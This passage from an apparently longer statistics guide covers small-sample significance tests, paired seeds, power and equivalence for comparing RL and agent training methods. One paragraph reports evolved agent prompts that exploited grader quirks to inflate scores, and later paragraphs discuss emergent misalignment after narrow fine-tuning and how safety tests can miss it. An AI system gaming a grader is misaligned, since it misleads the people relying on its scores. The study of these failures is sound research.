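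*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) gives two reasons why the percentile bootstrap interval is too narrow in small samples. First, resampling treats the observed scores as the whole population, and their spread around their own average is smaller than the population's spread. For a mean of n values, this shrinks the standard error by a factor of √((n-1)/n), which is 0.894 for five runs. Second, the interval makes no allowance for uncertainty in the standard error. In effect it uses a multiplier of 1.96, where a t-interval for the mean of five values uses 2.78, which narrows the interval by a further factor of 0.706.

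Together these make the interval for the mean of five runs miss the true value about 7.7% of the time on each side instead of 2.5%, so a nominal 95% interval is actually an 85% interval. The shortfall is smaller for a difference between two groups of five, because both groups help estimate the spread, but the same reasoning still gives a false-positive rate of about 12% for bell-shaped scores. Drawing more resamples does not help, because it only reproduces the same narrow interval more exactly.

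Researchers often choose the bootstrap for small samples because it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Hesterberg calls this "backward" because the percentile interval performs worst on small samples. He suggests widening the interval by using more extreme percentiles. For five values, these are the 0.1st and 99.9th instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th, although he finds that coverage is still poor.

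The narrow interval sometimes leads to the right conclusion. For the two variants of one algorithm that averaged 3,523 and 4,905 points with five runs each, Welch's test gave p = 0.1, while the bootstrap interval excluded zero. When Colas and colleagues used ten runs each, Welch's test also found a difference, with p = 0.0037. But an interval that is always too narrow will exclude zero more often whether or not there is a difference, so one correct result is little evidence that it is reliable.

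### How often the tests go wrong

The direct way to check a test is to apply it many times to data with no real difference and count the false positives. In their 2018 tutorial, Colas and colleagues repeatedly split 42 runs of a single algorithm into two random groups and tested the groups against each other at the 0.05 threshold. With fewer than ten runs per group, the bootstrap gave a false positive about 10% of the time, and Welch's test slightly more than 5%.

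Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, extended this to six tests and to score distributions that were bell-shaped, skewed with a long upper tail (log-normal) or two-peaked. They also trained 192 agents on HalfCheetah with each of two standard algorithms, SAC and TD3, and sampled from the real scores. To measure false positives, they gave both distributions the same centre, drew N scores from each, ran every test, and repeated this 1,000 times. To measure power, they shifted one distribution and repeated the procedure.

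Their power results already show a problem. The table shows how often five of the tests detected a true difference of half a standard deviation between two bell-shaped distributions. The ranked t-test is a t-test on the ranks of the scores.

| Runs per method | Welch | Mann-Whitney | Ranked t-test | Bootstrap | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 5% | 0% | 13% | 23% | 12% |
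| 5 | 9% | 7% | 11% | 21% | 11% |
| 10 | 19% | 17% | 18% | 26% | 18% |
| 50 | 69% | 68% | 68% | 72% | 69% |

With 50 runs, the choice of test hardly matters. With two runs, the bootstrap appears to be twelve times as powerful as Welch's test, but its power falls as runs are added. A test that really detected differences would gain power with more data, so the bootstrap's apparent advantage comes from reporting a difference between almost any two sets of runs, even when none exists.

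With two runs per method, one bootstrap resample in sixteen consists of B's worse run twice and A's better run twice. That is more than the 2.5% cut off at each end, so the interval always extends exactly to the difference between those two runs. It therefore excludes zero whenever the two groups do not overlap, which happens in one comparison out of three when the methods are identical.

The permutation column is stranger. With two runs per method, the smallest possible p-value is 0.33 for a two-sided test and 1/6 for a one-sided test, so an exact test could never report a difference at the 5% level. Yet the permutation test of Colas and colleagues reported one 30% of the time. They describe the test as rejecting when more than 95% of the relabelled differences fall "below" the original one. If their program counted ties as below, it would treat the p-value as zero whenever both runs of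 the better method beat both runs of the other, which is a version of the error that Phipson and Smyth described. This happens in about 30% of cases when the two distributions are half a standard deviation apart, which matches the reported rate. The recommendation never to use the permutation test with fewer than ten runs per method therefore seems to apply to this implementation. A permutation test that counts the original labelling and its ties has little power with three runs, but it does not produce too many false positives when the methods are identical.

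The ranked t-test has a similar flaw. With three runs per method, it gives a p-value of 0.02 when every run of one method scores higher than every run of the other, although this happens by chance 10% of the time when the methods do not differ. The exact Mann-Whitney test gives the correct p-value of 0.10, so it cannot reach significance at the 5% level with three runs per method.

#### Skewed and two-peaked scores

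Real scores are often far from bell-shaped, as Tanaka and Mahmood found with 100 runs per task. Welch's test was the most robust in the 2019 simulations, but when at least one distribution was skewed, its false-positive rate was sometimes around 10% rather than 5%, and adding runs did not reliably fix this. With two-peaked distributions, the rate was slightly too high for samples of fewer than ten runs.

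Both failures occur because a small sample can misrepresent the distribution it came from. A small sample from a skewed distribution will often miss the rare extreme runs, so its average is off and its spread is too small, which makes the t-statistic too large. If the distribution has two peaks, all the runs in a sample can fall in the same one. Suppose that half of all runs learn the task and half fail, and that two identical methods have three runs each. The chance that all three runs of one method succeed while all three runs of the other fail is 1 in 32, or 3%. When this happens, the scores are close together within each method and far apart between methods, so any t-test will report a clear difference. This case alone accounts for more than half of the 5% false positive rate that the test is meant to allow.

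The 2019 results support the textbook advice to use a rank test on such data only when both methods have the same skewed shape and one is shifted upwards. With 20 runs each and a shift of half a standard deviation, the Mann-Whitney test detected the difference 63% of the time and Welch's test 40%. But when one distribution was skewed and the other symmetric, the rank tests had a very high false-positive rate, which grew with the number of runs. When two-peaked distributions had unequal spreads, the rate stayed above 10% at every sample size.

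Part of this depends on what counts as a false positive. Colas and colleagues gave the two distributions equal medians and counted any detected difference as an error. The Mann-Whitney test responds to the probability that a random run of one method beats a random run of the other. If a skewed and a symmetric distribution have the same median, that probability is usually not one half, and more data make the imbalance easier to detect. A detection is then correct as a claim about which method wins more often, but wrong as a claim about medians. The excess false positives with unequal spreads are real errors, since the probability is exactly one half for two symmetric distributions with the same centre.

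*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026), which studies agents that can query an expert for advice, has far more data than most papers, with 100 seeds per method on three control tasks and 50 on a fourth. It uses the Mann-Whitney test because some of its score distributions have a long lower tail of runs that crash early, and the baseline's scores have several peaks on one task. The choice is defensible, but the methods' score distributions probably differ in shape as well as level, so a significant result shows that one method wins more head-to-head pairings, not necessarily that it has the higher average. The paper also reports the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the runs, which differs from both the ordinary average and what the Mann-Whitney test measures. If a fifth of a method's runs crash, the interquartile mean excludes all of them, while they count as losses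 in the Mann-Whitney test and lower the ordinary average.

Which quantity to compare depends on how the agents will be used. Crashes matter to someone who will train one agent and deploy it, but much less to someone who will train twenty and keep the best, who cares more about the upper end of the results.

#### What to use

The 2019 paper recommends Welch's t-test, with a threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.05 when the shape of the score distribution is in doubt, to keep the real false-positive rate under 5%. It advises against using the bootstrap with fewer than 50 runs per method, whereas the 2018 tutorial set the minimum at 20. On the paper's real data, where SAC and TD3 had moderately different spreads, the tests behaved well, except that the ranked t-test produced slightly too many false positives.

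The exact error rates in these simulations depend on the distributions simulated. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats the 2018 figures as "a study-specific calibration warning, not a universal preference for one test". It still considers Welch's test a better default than the equal-variance version, and it adds that agents built on language models may also split into complete successes and early failures. That possibility justifies plotting every run before choosing a test, but not trying several tests and reporting the one with the smallest p-value. For lists as short as those in the worked example, running both Welch's test and an exact permutation test is a sensible check if the researcher reports both. If the results disagree sharply, the conclusion depends on an assumption about the shape of the score distribution that five runs are too few to verify.

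The choice of test also cannot make up for too few runs, which the next section covers. In the worked example, p-values of 0.18, 0.19 and 0.31 all leave open whether the two sets of runs differ.

### Runs that succeed or fail

Sometimes the natural result of a training run is a yes or no, such as whether a robot learned to walk. The data for comparing two methods are then two counts, for example 3 successes in 10 runs of method A and 8 in 10 runs of method B.

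Fisher's exact test applies the relabelling idea to counts. One method succeeded in 3 of its 10 runs and the other in 8 of 10, which makes 11 successes in 20 runs. If the methods do not differ, any 10 of the 20 runs were equally likely to carry the label A, and the test computes the probability of each possible split of the 11 successes. A split at least as uneven as 3 against 8 has a probability of 0.07, so success rates of 30% and 80% do not differ significantly with ten runs each. With five runs each, the only results that reach 0.05 are 0 against 4, 0 against 5 and 1 against 5 successes. A result of 1 against 4 gives p = 0.21.

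A success rate also needs an interval. The simple formula, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, breaks down with few runs. For 8 of 10 it gives 55% to 105%, and for 0 of 10 it gives an interval of no width at all. The Wilson interval avoids this by finding all true success rates that would be compatible with the observed count. With p̂ the observed rate, n the number of runs and z = 1.96, it is

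(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1-p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 8 of 10 this gives 49% to 94%, and for 3 of 10 it gives 11% to 60%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval is a more cautious alternative. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which studies language models trained with random rewards, uses it for success rates over training seeds. With no successes in eight runs, the interval extends up to 37%, compared with 32% for the Wilson interval. The limit is 37% because a method with that success rate would still have a 2.5% chance of failing all eight runs.

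When the score is a number, converting it into success or failure loses information. If success in the worked example means a score of at least 65, then A succeeds in 2 of 5 runs and B in 4 of 5, and the p-value rises from 0.19 to 0.52. The conversion also lets the researcher move the cut-off after seeing the scores. It is most justified when the scores fall into two separate clusters or when the task itself defines success.

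### Shared seeds

All the tests so far treat the two lists as unrelated. Many researchers instead train both methods with the same seeds, so that run 1 of A and run 1 of B have something in common, and then analyse the difference within each pair. If σA and σB are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores, ρ is the correlation between the scores of paired runs and N is the number of pairs, the variance of the average difference is

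(σA² + σB² - 2ρσAσB)/N

If the runs are unrelated, ρ is zero, so the last term is zero and pairing does not change the variance. Pairing reduces the variance if the results are positively correlated and increases it if they are negatively correlated.

Suppose the scores in the worked data are listed in order of seed, so that seed 1 gave 62 for A and 70 for B, and so on. The differences are then 8, 7, 6, 7 and 2. Their average is still 6, but the standard error drops from 4.10 to 1.05 because the differences vary so little. A paired t-test gives p = 0.005, with an interval from 3.1 to 8.9. The correlation between the two lists is 0.94, and nearly all the spread in the original lists is variation between seeds that affected both methods alike.

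The exact test for paired data flips the sign of each difference, because if the methods do not differ, it was arbitrary which score in a pair belonged to which method. Five pairs have 32 combinations of signs. All five differences here are positive, which is the most extreme case, so the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. This is the smallest p-value the test can give with five pairs. It is higher than the minimum for the unpaired permutation test, and getting below 0.05 takes six pairs. *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports no significance test on one of its benchmarks and points out that five paired runs could not have reached 0.05. Assuming that the differences are normally distributed lowers the p-value from 0.0625 to 0.005. The sign-flipping test needs only the weaker assumption of symmetry, under which, as *When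 +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) notes, permutation tests control false positives even in small samples.

For success-or-failure results, the paired equivalent is the exact McNemar test, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses. The test counts only the seeds on which one method succeeds and the other fails. If B succeeds and A fails on five seeds and the reverse never happens, the p-value is again 0.0625.

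A paired bootstrap has the same small-sample weakness as the unpaired one. If every difference is positive, every resample average is positive too, so the interval excludes zero. With four pairs and two identical methods, all four differences have the same sign one time in eight, so the interval excludes zero at least 12.5% of the time. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) trains image detectors with four matched seeds per setting. It computes intervals from all possible resamples of the four runs, but warns readers not to use whether an interval excludes zero as a significance test, and it plots the individual seeds.

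#### A case where pairing worked

*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (December 2025) measured the benefit in a simulated economy where a government agent learns tax policy while 100 households learn how much to work, save and spend. It compared governments that could also pay a universal basic income with governments that could not, using 22 shared seeds, or 44 runs, for each of three government objectives. The correlation between paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 across the objectives and the two reported measures, output and wealth inequality.

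With an objective that combined output and equality, basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a standard measure of inequality, by 0.039. The paired interval for the change was -0.052 to -0.027. Ignoring the pairing in the same 44 runs gave an interval of -0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. For output per person, the unpaired interval was ten times as wide as the paired one. If results vary equally under the two methods being compared, pairing reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of 1/(1-ρ), where ρ is the correlation between paired results. At a correlation of 0.9, the 44 runs are therefore as informative as 440 unpaired ones.

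The study suggests that the correlations are high because training seems to settle into one of a few distinct tax regimes. The seed largely determines which one, and adding basic income only adjusts the policy within that regime. The median distance between the two governments' results on output was typically less than 15% of the variation between seeds, which supports this explanation. For wealth inequality it was 50 to 70%, which fits the weaker correlations on that measure. The two methods were also nearly the same. They used the same learning algorithm and settings, but one government had one more quantity to choose.

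#### When training destroys the correlation

Neural networks often do not preserve this kind of link. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network for a while, copied it, and slightly changed the copy's weights. They then trained both on the same data in the same order, with every other source of randomness fixed. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to make the two networks reach different solutions, but the same change later had little effect.

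Two different training methods differ by much more than one weight after their first update, so giving them the same initial weights is unlikely to keep their training similar for long. Kwok and colleagues measured whether copies of image and language networks ended in the same region of weight space, but two networks can reach different solutions that score equally well. Their result makes it plausible that runs with a shared start lose their correlation, but it does not measure that correlation. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* provides more direct evidence for agents because it found near-zero correlation between runs with a shared start.

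Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable in their experiments. Language-model agents that start from the same pretrained model may therefore retain more of the shared structure. This is not guaranteed, because stability varied greatly between tasks and more pretraining sometimes reduced it.

Sharing a seed can also fail to link the runs if one generator supplies all the random numbers. If method B has a larger network than method A, B uses more numbers to set its initial weights, and every later draw differs from A's. The two runs then face different starting positions, maps and events. Separate generators for the network and the environment avoid this.

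Pairing is more dependable at the evaluation stage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends paired differences when two algorithms face the same scenario seeds. Their scores are likely to be correlated, because a hard map is usually hard for both agents. But pairing removes only some of the evaluation noise σ and does not remove the variation between training runs.

Pairing can also widen the typical interval when the correlation is weak. A paired analysis of five seeds estimates the spread from only five differences, so its multiplier is 2.78, compared with about 2.31 for an unpaired analysis of the same runs. The correlation has to exceed roughly 0.3 before pairing shortens the typical interval with five seeds, and about 0.5 with three. According to the December 2025 study, pairing matches an independent comparison when the correlation is weak, but this is true only of the variance,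 not of the interval.

A researcher should therefore decide before training whether the analysis will be paired, ideally based on a correlation measured in earlier runs. Five pairs are too few to estimate the correlation well, and picking the better-looking analysis afterwards inflates false positives. Matching runs after training is the extreme form of this mistake. If the ten scores in the worked example came from unrelated seeds and someone sorted both lists before subtracting, the differences would be 6, 4, 6, 7 and 7, and a paired t-test would give p = 0.0004. Sorting makes any two lists look strongly correlated, and the small p-value comes entirely from that.

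## What a small number of runs cannot show

In the previous section's example, method B averaged 6 points more than method A over five runs each, but none of the tests could distinguish the two methods. More runs would show whether B is better, and a short calculation roughly estimates how many are needed.

### The number of runs a difference requires

Suppose a researcher trains N agents with each of two methods and evaluates each agent once. The score of one run has variance τ² + σ², the average of N runs has variance (τ² + σ²)/N, and the gap between two independent averages has twice that. The standard error of the gap is therefore

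SE = √(2(τ² + σ²)/N)

A two-sided test at the 0.05 threshold reports a difference when the observed gap is larger than about 1.96 standard errors. This multiplier is z₁. Let Δ be the true difference between the methods. If Δ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap would fall short of the threshold half the time, so the power would be only 50%. To reach 80% power, Δ has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because a normally distributed quantity lands above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time. This second multiplier is z₂. The requirement is then Δ = (z₁ + z₂) × SE, and solving for N gives

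N = 2(z₁ + z₂)²(τ² + σ²)/Δ²

With these values, 2(z₁ + z₂)² is 15.7, so the number of runs needed per method is about 16 divided by the square of the standardised effect size. For 90% power, z₂ rises to 1.28 and the 15.7 becomes 21. If each agent is evaluated M times, σ²/M replaces σ².

In the first section's example, τ = 8 and σ = 6, so a single run's score has a standard deviation of 10 points. Detecting a true difference of 10 points then takes 16 runs per method, detecting 5 points takes 63, and detecting 2.5 points takes 252. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs because Δ is squared in the formula.

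Simulations by Colas and colleagues are consistent with this. When the means of two bell-shaped distributions differed by one standard deviation, Welch's test detected the difference 27% of the time with five runs per method, 55% with ten and 86% with 20. The formula somewhat underestimates the runs needed in very small experiments because it treats the run-level standard deviation as known. For a difference of two standard deviations it gives four runs, but five runs reached only 77% power in the simulations. Adding one or two runs when the formula gives a small number roughly corrects for this.

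Colas and colleagues also report that 10 to 15 runs per method were enough to reach 80% power on their real HalfCheetah data, where SAC led TD3 by 0.93 standard deviations. The formula gives 19 runs. In their own simulations, ten runs gave 55% power for a slightly larger effect, which also suggests that 10 is too few, so 19 is the safer choice.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies the same formula to language models trained with program-checked rewards. With a standard deviation between seeds of about 5 points, a 5-point gain needs 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain needs 44, and a 2-point gain needs 99. These counts were calculated rather than tested in training runs. They hold only if the 5 points is the spread between independent runs, and Verma warns against substituting the variation between checkpoints of one run or the sampling error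 of a test set. The book is not fully consistent, because a table lists 16 seeds for a 5-point gain while its caption describes three as defensible.

Lower variance also reduces the number of runs needed. Verma compared setups that stored numbers in 4-bit and 16-bit formats, and the standard deviation between seeds was about three times smaller in the 4-bit setup. That cut the runs required for one claim from 56 to about 7. However, the result then describes the 4-bit setup, and the difference between two methods may not be the same in another setup.

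### How wide the intervals are

A confidence interval shows how precisely the finished runs estimate the difference between two methods. If the methods have equal spread and N runs each, the half-width of the 95% interval is the t multiplier times √(2/N), in units of the estimated run-level standard deviation.

| Runs per method | 95% half-width on the difference | True difference detected 80% of the time | 95% range for the true standard deviation |
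|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.6 to 2.9 times |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 to 1.8 times |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 to 1.5 times |

The two middle columns are in units of the run-level standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 10 points, a measured gain of 8 points from three runs per method has an interval from about -15 to 31. Even the first digit of the gain is uncertain, so reporting it as "8.0" or "8.2" overstates the experiment's precision.

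The last column is about estimating the spread across runs of one method. Three runs give a very poor estimate of it. If scores are normally distributed, the standard deviation of three runs falls below the true value 63% of the time, and below half the true value 22% of the time, so a small spread among three runs is weak evidence that a method is stable.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fine-tuned a language model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek, and compared corpora, data selection methods and training schedules by one accuracy score. It then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This range of 7.7 points was larger than every difference between recipes that the paper had been interpreting, and it withdrew five conclusions. It kept one recipe effect of 6.9 points because that result came from 15 independently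 trained models.

Three pilot runs are enough to show that the noise is large, but not to choose the sample size for a larger experiment. The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. If the true standard deviation is 4.4 points, detecting the largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, at 90% power takes 11 runs per method. At the lower end of the interval it would take three runs per method, and at the upper end about 400.

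The same three models were similar in other respects. All three almost always reasoned in Greek, and their median reasoning lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words. The unmodified model never reasoned in Greek on 1,000 questions. A few runs are enough to establish the switch to Greek, because it is far larger than the spread between runs.

Faster simulators make it possible to measure how the intervals narrow as seeds are added. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, where an agent has to earn reward while keeping some measure of harm below a limit. The simulation runs entirely on a graphics processor, so the researchers could train eight algorithms on eight tasks with 20 seeds each. The half-width of the 95% interval averaged about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Further seeds narrowed the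 intervals less, and the researchers used ten for their main results.

However, the point where the curve flattens does not show how many seeds are enough. If each of two algorithms has an interval of 22% either way, the interval for their difference is about 31% either way, so a 10% lead falls within it. The intervals also varied by task, and with ten seeds they were about 5% either way on two navigation tasks and about 30% on three others, including one where a six-legged robot has to walk with some of its feet off the ground.

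On two tasks, pushing a block to a goal and reaching for a target with a robot arm, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. The first three runs happened to have similar scores, and the next 17 varied more. For bell-shaped scores and intervals with the usual t multiplier, this should happen to a single method only about 3% of the time. A likelier cause is that an agent occasionally fails to learn anything useful, which is how Tomilin and colleagues explain the wide intervals on their hardest tasks. Three runs can easily miss such failures.

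### Significant results overstate the difference

An experiment with too few runs usually misses a true difference. When it does find one, the measured difference is usually too large, because only large gaps reach statistical significance. With five runs per method and a run-level standard deviation of 10 points, the observed gap has to be about 15 points to reach p < 0.05. If the true difference is 5 points, the gap gets that large only when chance adds about 10 points or more.

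The table gives the results of a t-test in this design for three possible true differences, assuming bell-shaped scores.

| True difference | Experiments that reach p < 0.05 | Average size of the significant gaps | Significant gaps in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 29% | 17 points | 0.1% |
| 5 points | 11% | 15 points | 4% |
| 1 point | 5% | 13 points | 34% |

The average gap among significant results is between 13 and 17 points whether the method is truly better by 10 points or by 1, because the significance threshold mostly determines its size. In the last row, a third of the significant results favour the worse method.

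*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) distinguishes two errors in statistically significant results. A Type M (magnitude) error is an overestimate of the effect, measured by the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect. A Type S (sign) error is a significant estimate in the wrong direction. For normally distributed estimates, exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and sign errors when it is below about 10%. At 80% power, significant estimates are too large by only 12% on average, and sign errors almost never occur.

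Gelman and Carlin's main example is a published claim that attractive parents have more daughters. In a survey of 2,972 people, 56% of the first-born children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The p-value was 0.015 and the standard error was 3.3 points. Earlier research on sex ratios had mostly found differences of around 1 point or less, so they asked what a study of this size would produce if the true difference were 1 point. Such a study would reach significance about 6% of the time. A significant estimate would have the wrong sign in 19% of cases and be about eight times too large on average. Nearly 3,000 people were too few because the standard error was more than three times the plausible effect.

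The calculation needs a plausible true effect from outside the experiment, because the observed effect is the number in doubt. Using the observed effect to plan a follow-up experiment is the same mistake. Suppose a team measures a significant 15-point gain from five runs per method when the true difference is 5 points. If it assumes a 15-point effect, it will plan seven runs per method for the replication. With seven runs, the chance of detecting the true difference is about one in seven, so the team may conclude that the replication failed when the original estimate was too high.

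*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these two statistics are less useful than their popularity suggests. It points out that the exaggeration comes from selectively reporting significant results, and it recommends statistics that address this directly. One is the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that would be significant in the given design, which is 15 points in the example. It also recommends testing whether a difference exceeds some minimum that matters, instead of whether it differs from zero. This advice is sound, and a critical effect size is easier to report than the two statistics because it requires no guess about the true effect. But readers of a published significant result can't undo the selection that got it published, so for them guessing a plausible true effect is a useful check.

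### Published margins between self-improving agents

The largest measurement of these problems in work on agents is a 2026 study by Zeng and colleagues. It examines "agent evolution", the cycle of rewriting and selection mentioned earlier, which changes the prompts, stored skills, memories or code around a frozen language model. They ran seven published methods with six models on four benchmarks: household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld), spreadsheet editing (SpreadsheetBench), questions about US Treasury documents (OfficeQA) and command-line work (Terminal-Bench). They ran most methods 8 times in each setting and others 16 times, and tested every resulting agent 8 or 16 times. The study includes 1,030 independent runs in total.

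Scores from a single run, evaluated once, typically had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 4.1 points, depending on the benchmark. Zeng and colleagues surveyed nine papers that introduce such methods and extracted 171 results comparing a new method with others. The new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and the middle half of the margins ranged from 1.2 to 6.6 points. None of the results included a variance estimate, and only six were averaged over more than one run.

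The table applies the formula from the start of this section, at 80% power, to the quartiles of those margins. The last column comes from a simulation that gave each of four methods one randomly chosen run and one evaluation, and counted how often the highest-scoring method also had the best average over all runs.

| Benchmark | Runs for 1.2 points | Runs for 3.4 points | Runs for 6.6 points | Single runs pick the best of four |
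|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 | 67% |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 | 51% |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench | 181 | 23 | 6 | 33% |

On Terminal-Bench, picking the best of the four methods from one run each is little better than guessing at random, which would be right 25% of the time. This may be partly because the methods are nearly equal there, in which case choosing the wrong one matters little. The averages that define the "best" method are also uncertain. On ALFWorld, runs vary almost as much, but the methods' averages are further apart, so one run per method identifies the best one more often.

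The estimate of 5 to 23 runs for a median margin is probably too low. Published margins usually come from one run of a method that researchers chose to publish, so they tend to exaggerate the true lead. If the typical true lead is half as large, the required number of runs quadruples to between 20 and 92.

Repeated evaluation helps more here than in most reinforcement learning, because the evaluation noise σ was larger than the run-to-run variation τ on three of the four benchmarks. With many evaluations of each agent, detecting a 3.4-point difference would take about 1 run on SpreadsheetBench, 5 on OfficeQA, 9 on ALFWorld and 3 on Terminal-Bench. The 1 is an artefact of the formula, since a single run gives no estimate of the spread. Evaluation still cannot replace training runs, but whether more evaluations or more runs would help more depends on which variance is larger, so a team has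 to measure both.

The same noise affects decisions inside a run. Zeng and colleagues collected 100 candidate skills, short texts that tell the agent how to approach a task, and measured the true quality of each with many attempts. A selector that saw one attempt per skill chose the better of two only 49.7% of the time. They also re-evaluated every version from 16 evolution runs of two methods. The scores recorded by the programs showed improvements of 6.9 to 9.0 points, but careful re-evaluation on the same tasks showed changes ranging from a 0.4-point gain to a 3.2-point loss.

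Some reported gains are far too large to be noise, and Zeng and colleagues audited those separately. They picked out the single instruction in an evolved prompt that seemed most responsible for the gain and added only that sentence to the original agent. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a gain above 3 points, the sentence alone recovered a median of 90% of the gain. It usually exploited a quirk of the scoring. For example, the grader for one mathematics benchmark accepted answers only as bare integers. When they repaired the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. More runs would not have exposed these faults, because the gains were repeatable and a small standard error rules out only chance.

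### When a test finds no difference

With few runs, "no significant difference" mostly means that the experiment was small, but papers often treat it as if it meant that the methods are equally good.

The main finding of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* is about seed noise, but the paper also includes a passage titled "Data selection does nothing". A model trained on 15,607 examples chosen for the structure of their reasoning scored 69.5, and a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples scored 69.0. But if single runs have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 6.2 points. The result is therefore compatible with a benefit of over 10 points or a loss of about the same size, and it cannot rule out the benefit of more than 2 points that the researchers had predicted.

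Showing that two methods are practically equal requires an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the methods differ by at least this margin. Researchers usually run two one-sided tests at the 0.05 level, one to rule out a difference above the margin and one to rule out a difference below minus the margin, and both must reject. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% on its own side.

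In the worked example from the previous section, B led A by 6 points with a standard error of 4.10. If the team had decided that differences under 5 points do not matter, showing equivalence would require the 90% interval to lie between -5 and 5, but it runs from about -1.6 to 13.6. The 95% interval includes zero, so the experiment has not shown a difference either, and the result is inconclusive.

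If two methods are equal, showing that they are equivalent within a margin m with 80% power requires about 17(τ² + σ²)/m² runs per method. In the worked example, with an average variance of 42 and a margin of 5 points, that is 29 runs per method. Small experiments can't establish equivalence within a useful margin. Even if the two averages were identical, the 90% interval for their difference would extend 1.7 standard deviations either side of zero with three runs per method, 1.2 with five, 0.8 with ten and 0.5 with 20.

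The same interval also supports a stricter test of superiority. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* recommends testing against a minimum effect, which requires the whole interval to lie above the margin. A method that is certainly better, but by too little to matter, passes the ordinary test and fails this one.

### Behaviour that no run showed

Sometimes the question is whether a training method ever produces a certain behaviour, such as an agent that cheats or fails completely. If the true share of runs with the behaviour is p, and runs are independent, the probability that n runs all lack it is (1 - p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with seeing none, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this probability 5%:

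p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, none with the behaviour | True rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

So a behaviour can be absent from three runs even if most runs would show it. The limits here are one-sided. The Clopper-Pearson interval in the previous section cuts off 2.5% at each end, so its upper limits are a little higher, at 71% for three runs. For larger n, the one-sided limit is close to 3/n (the rule of three).

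The formula also gives the number of runs needed to have a good chance of seeing a rare behaviour. If a behaviour appears in 10% of runs, 29 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one case. If it appears in 1% of runs, the same chance requires 299 runs.

It also matters whether n counts questions or training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* uses the rule of three for its unmodified model, which reasoned in Greek on none of 1,000 questions, and puts the upper limit on the rate at 0.3%. That limit is correct for this one model on questions of this kind. But if a team trains three agents, tests each on 1,000 questions and finds no bad answer, it cannot pool the results into 3,000 trials and conclude that the training method produces bad behaviour in at most 0.1% of cases. It can say that these three agents rarely misbehave on such questions, but the share of future runs that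 would produce a misbehaving agent could still be 63%.

Language models fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples can also behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes the effect as broad but varying across evaluation questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that questions drew more harmful answers the closer they lay to the training data in the base model's internal representation. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged -0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. A safety test whose questions all lie far from the training data could therefore miss the behaviour.

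Testing too few agents is a separate risk. Suppose a quarter of fine-tuning runs on some dataset produced a misaligned model. There would be a 42% chance that none of three runs produced one, and asking those three models more questions would not reveal the problem. A safety test therefore needs both varied questions and several training runs, because neither can replace the other.

The same limit applies when a search fails to find good behaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried different learning schedules on one narrow fine-tuning task, looking for runs that fitted the training data as well but stayed better aligned in general, and did not find strong examples. How strongly this suggests that such runs don't exist depends on how many independent runs the search included. Ten unsuccessful runs would not rule out a success rate of one in four.

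A few positive cases also give little information about how often such cases occur. In the three-seed experiment with the Greek model, two runs scored about 76 and one scored 68.7, and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* suggests that roughly one run in three scores about 8 points low. The exact 95% confidence interval for one case in three runs is 1% to 91%, so the experiment shows that such runs happen but not whether they are rare or usual.

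## Short sequences of generations

Some projects have few separate training runs but several generations. A team trains a population of agents, uses it to train the next population, and has ten scores after ten rounds. All ten come from a single lineage, so counting them as ten independent repetitions is pseudoreplication.

A new generation of agents can inherit weights, training data, opponents or a teacher to imitate, and any of these can pass on the effects of chance in earlier generations. If generation 3 happens to settle on a weak opening move, generation 4 trains against that opening and may never learn to respond to a better one, even though it started from random weights.

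### How much ten linked generations are worth

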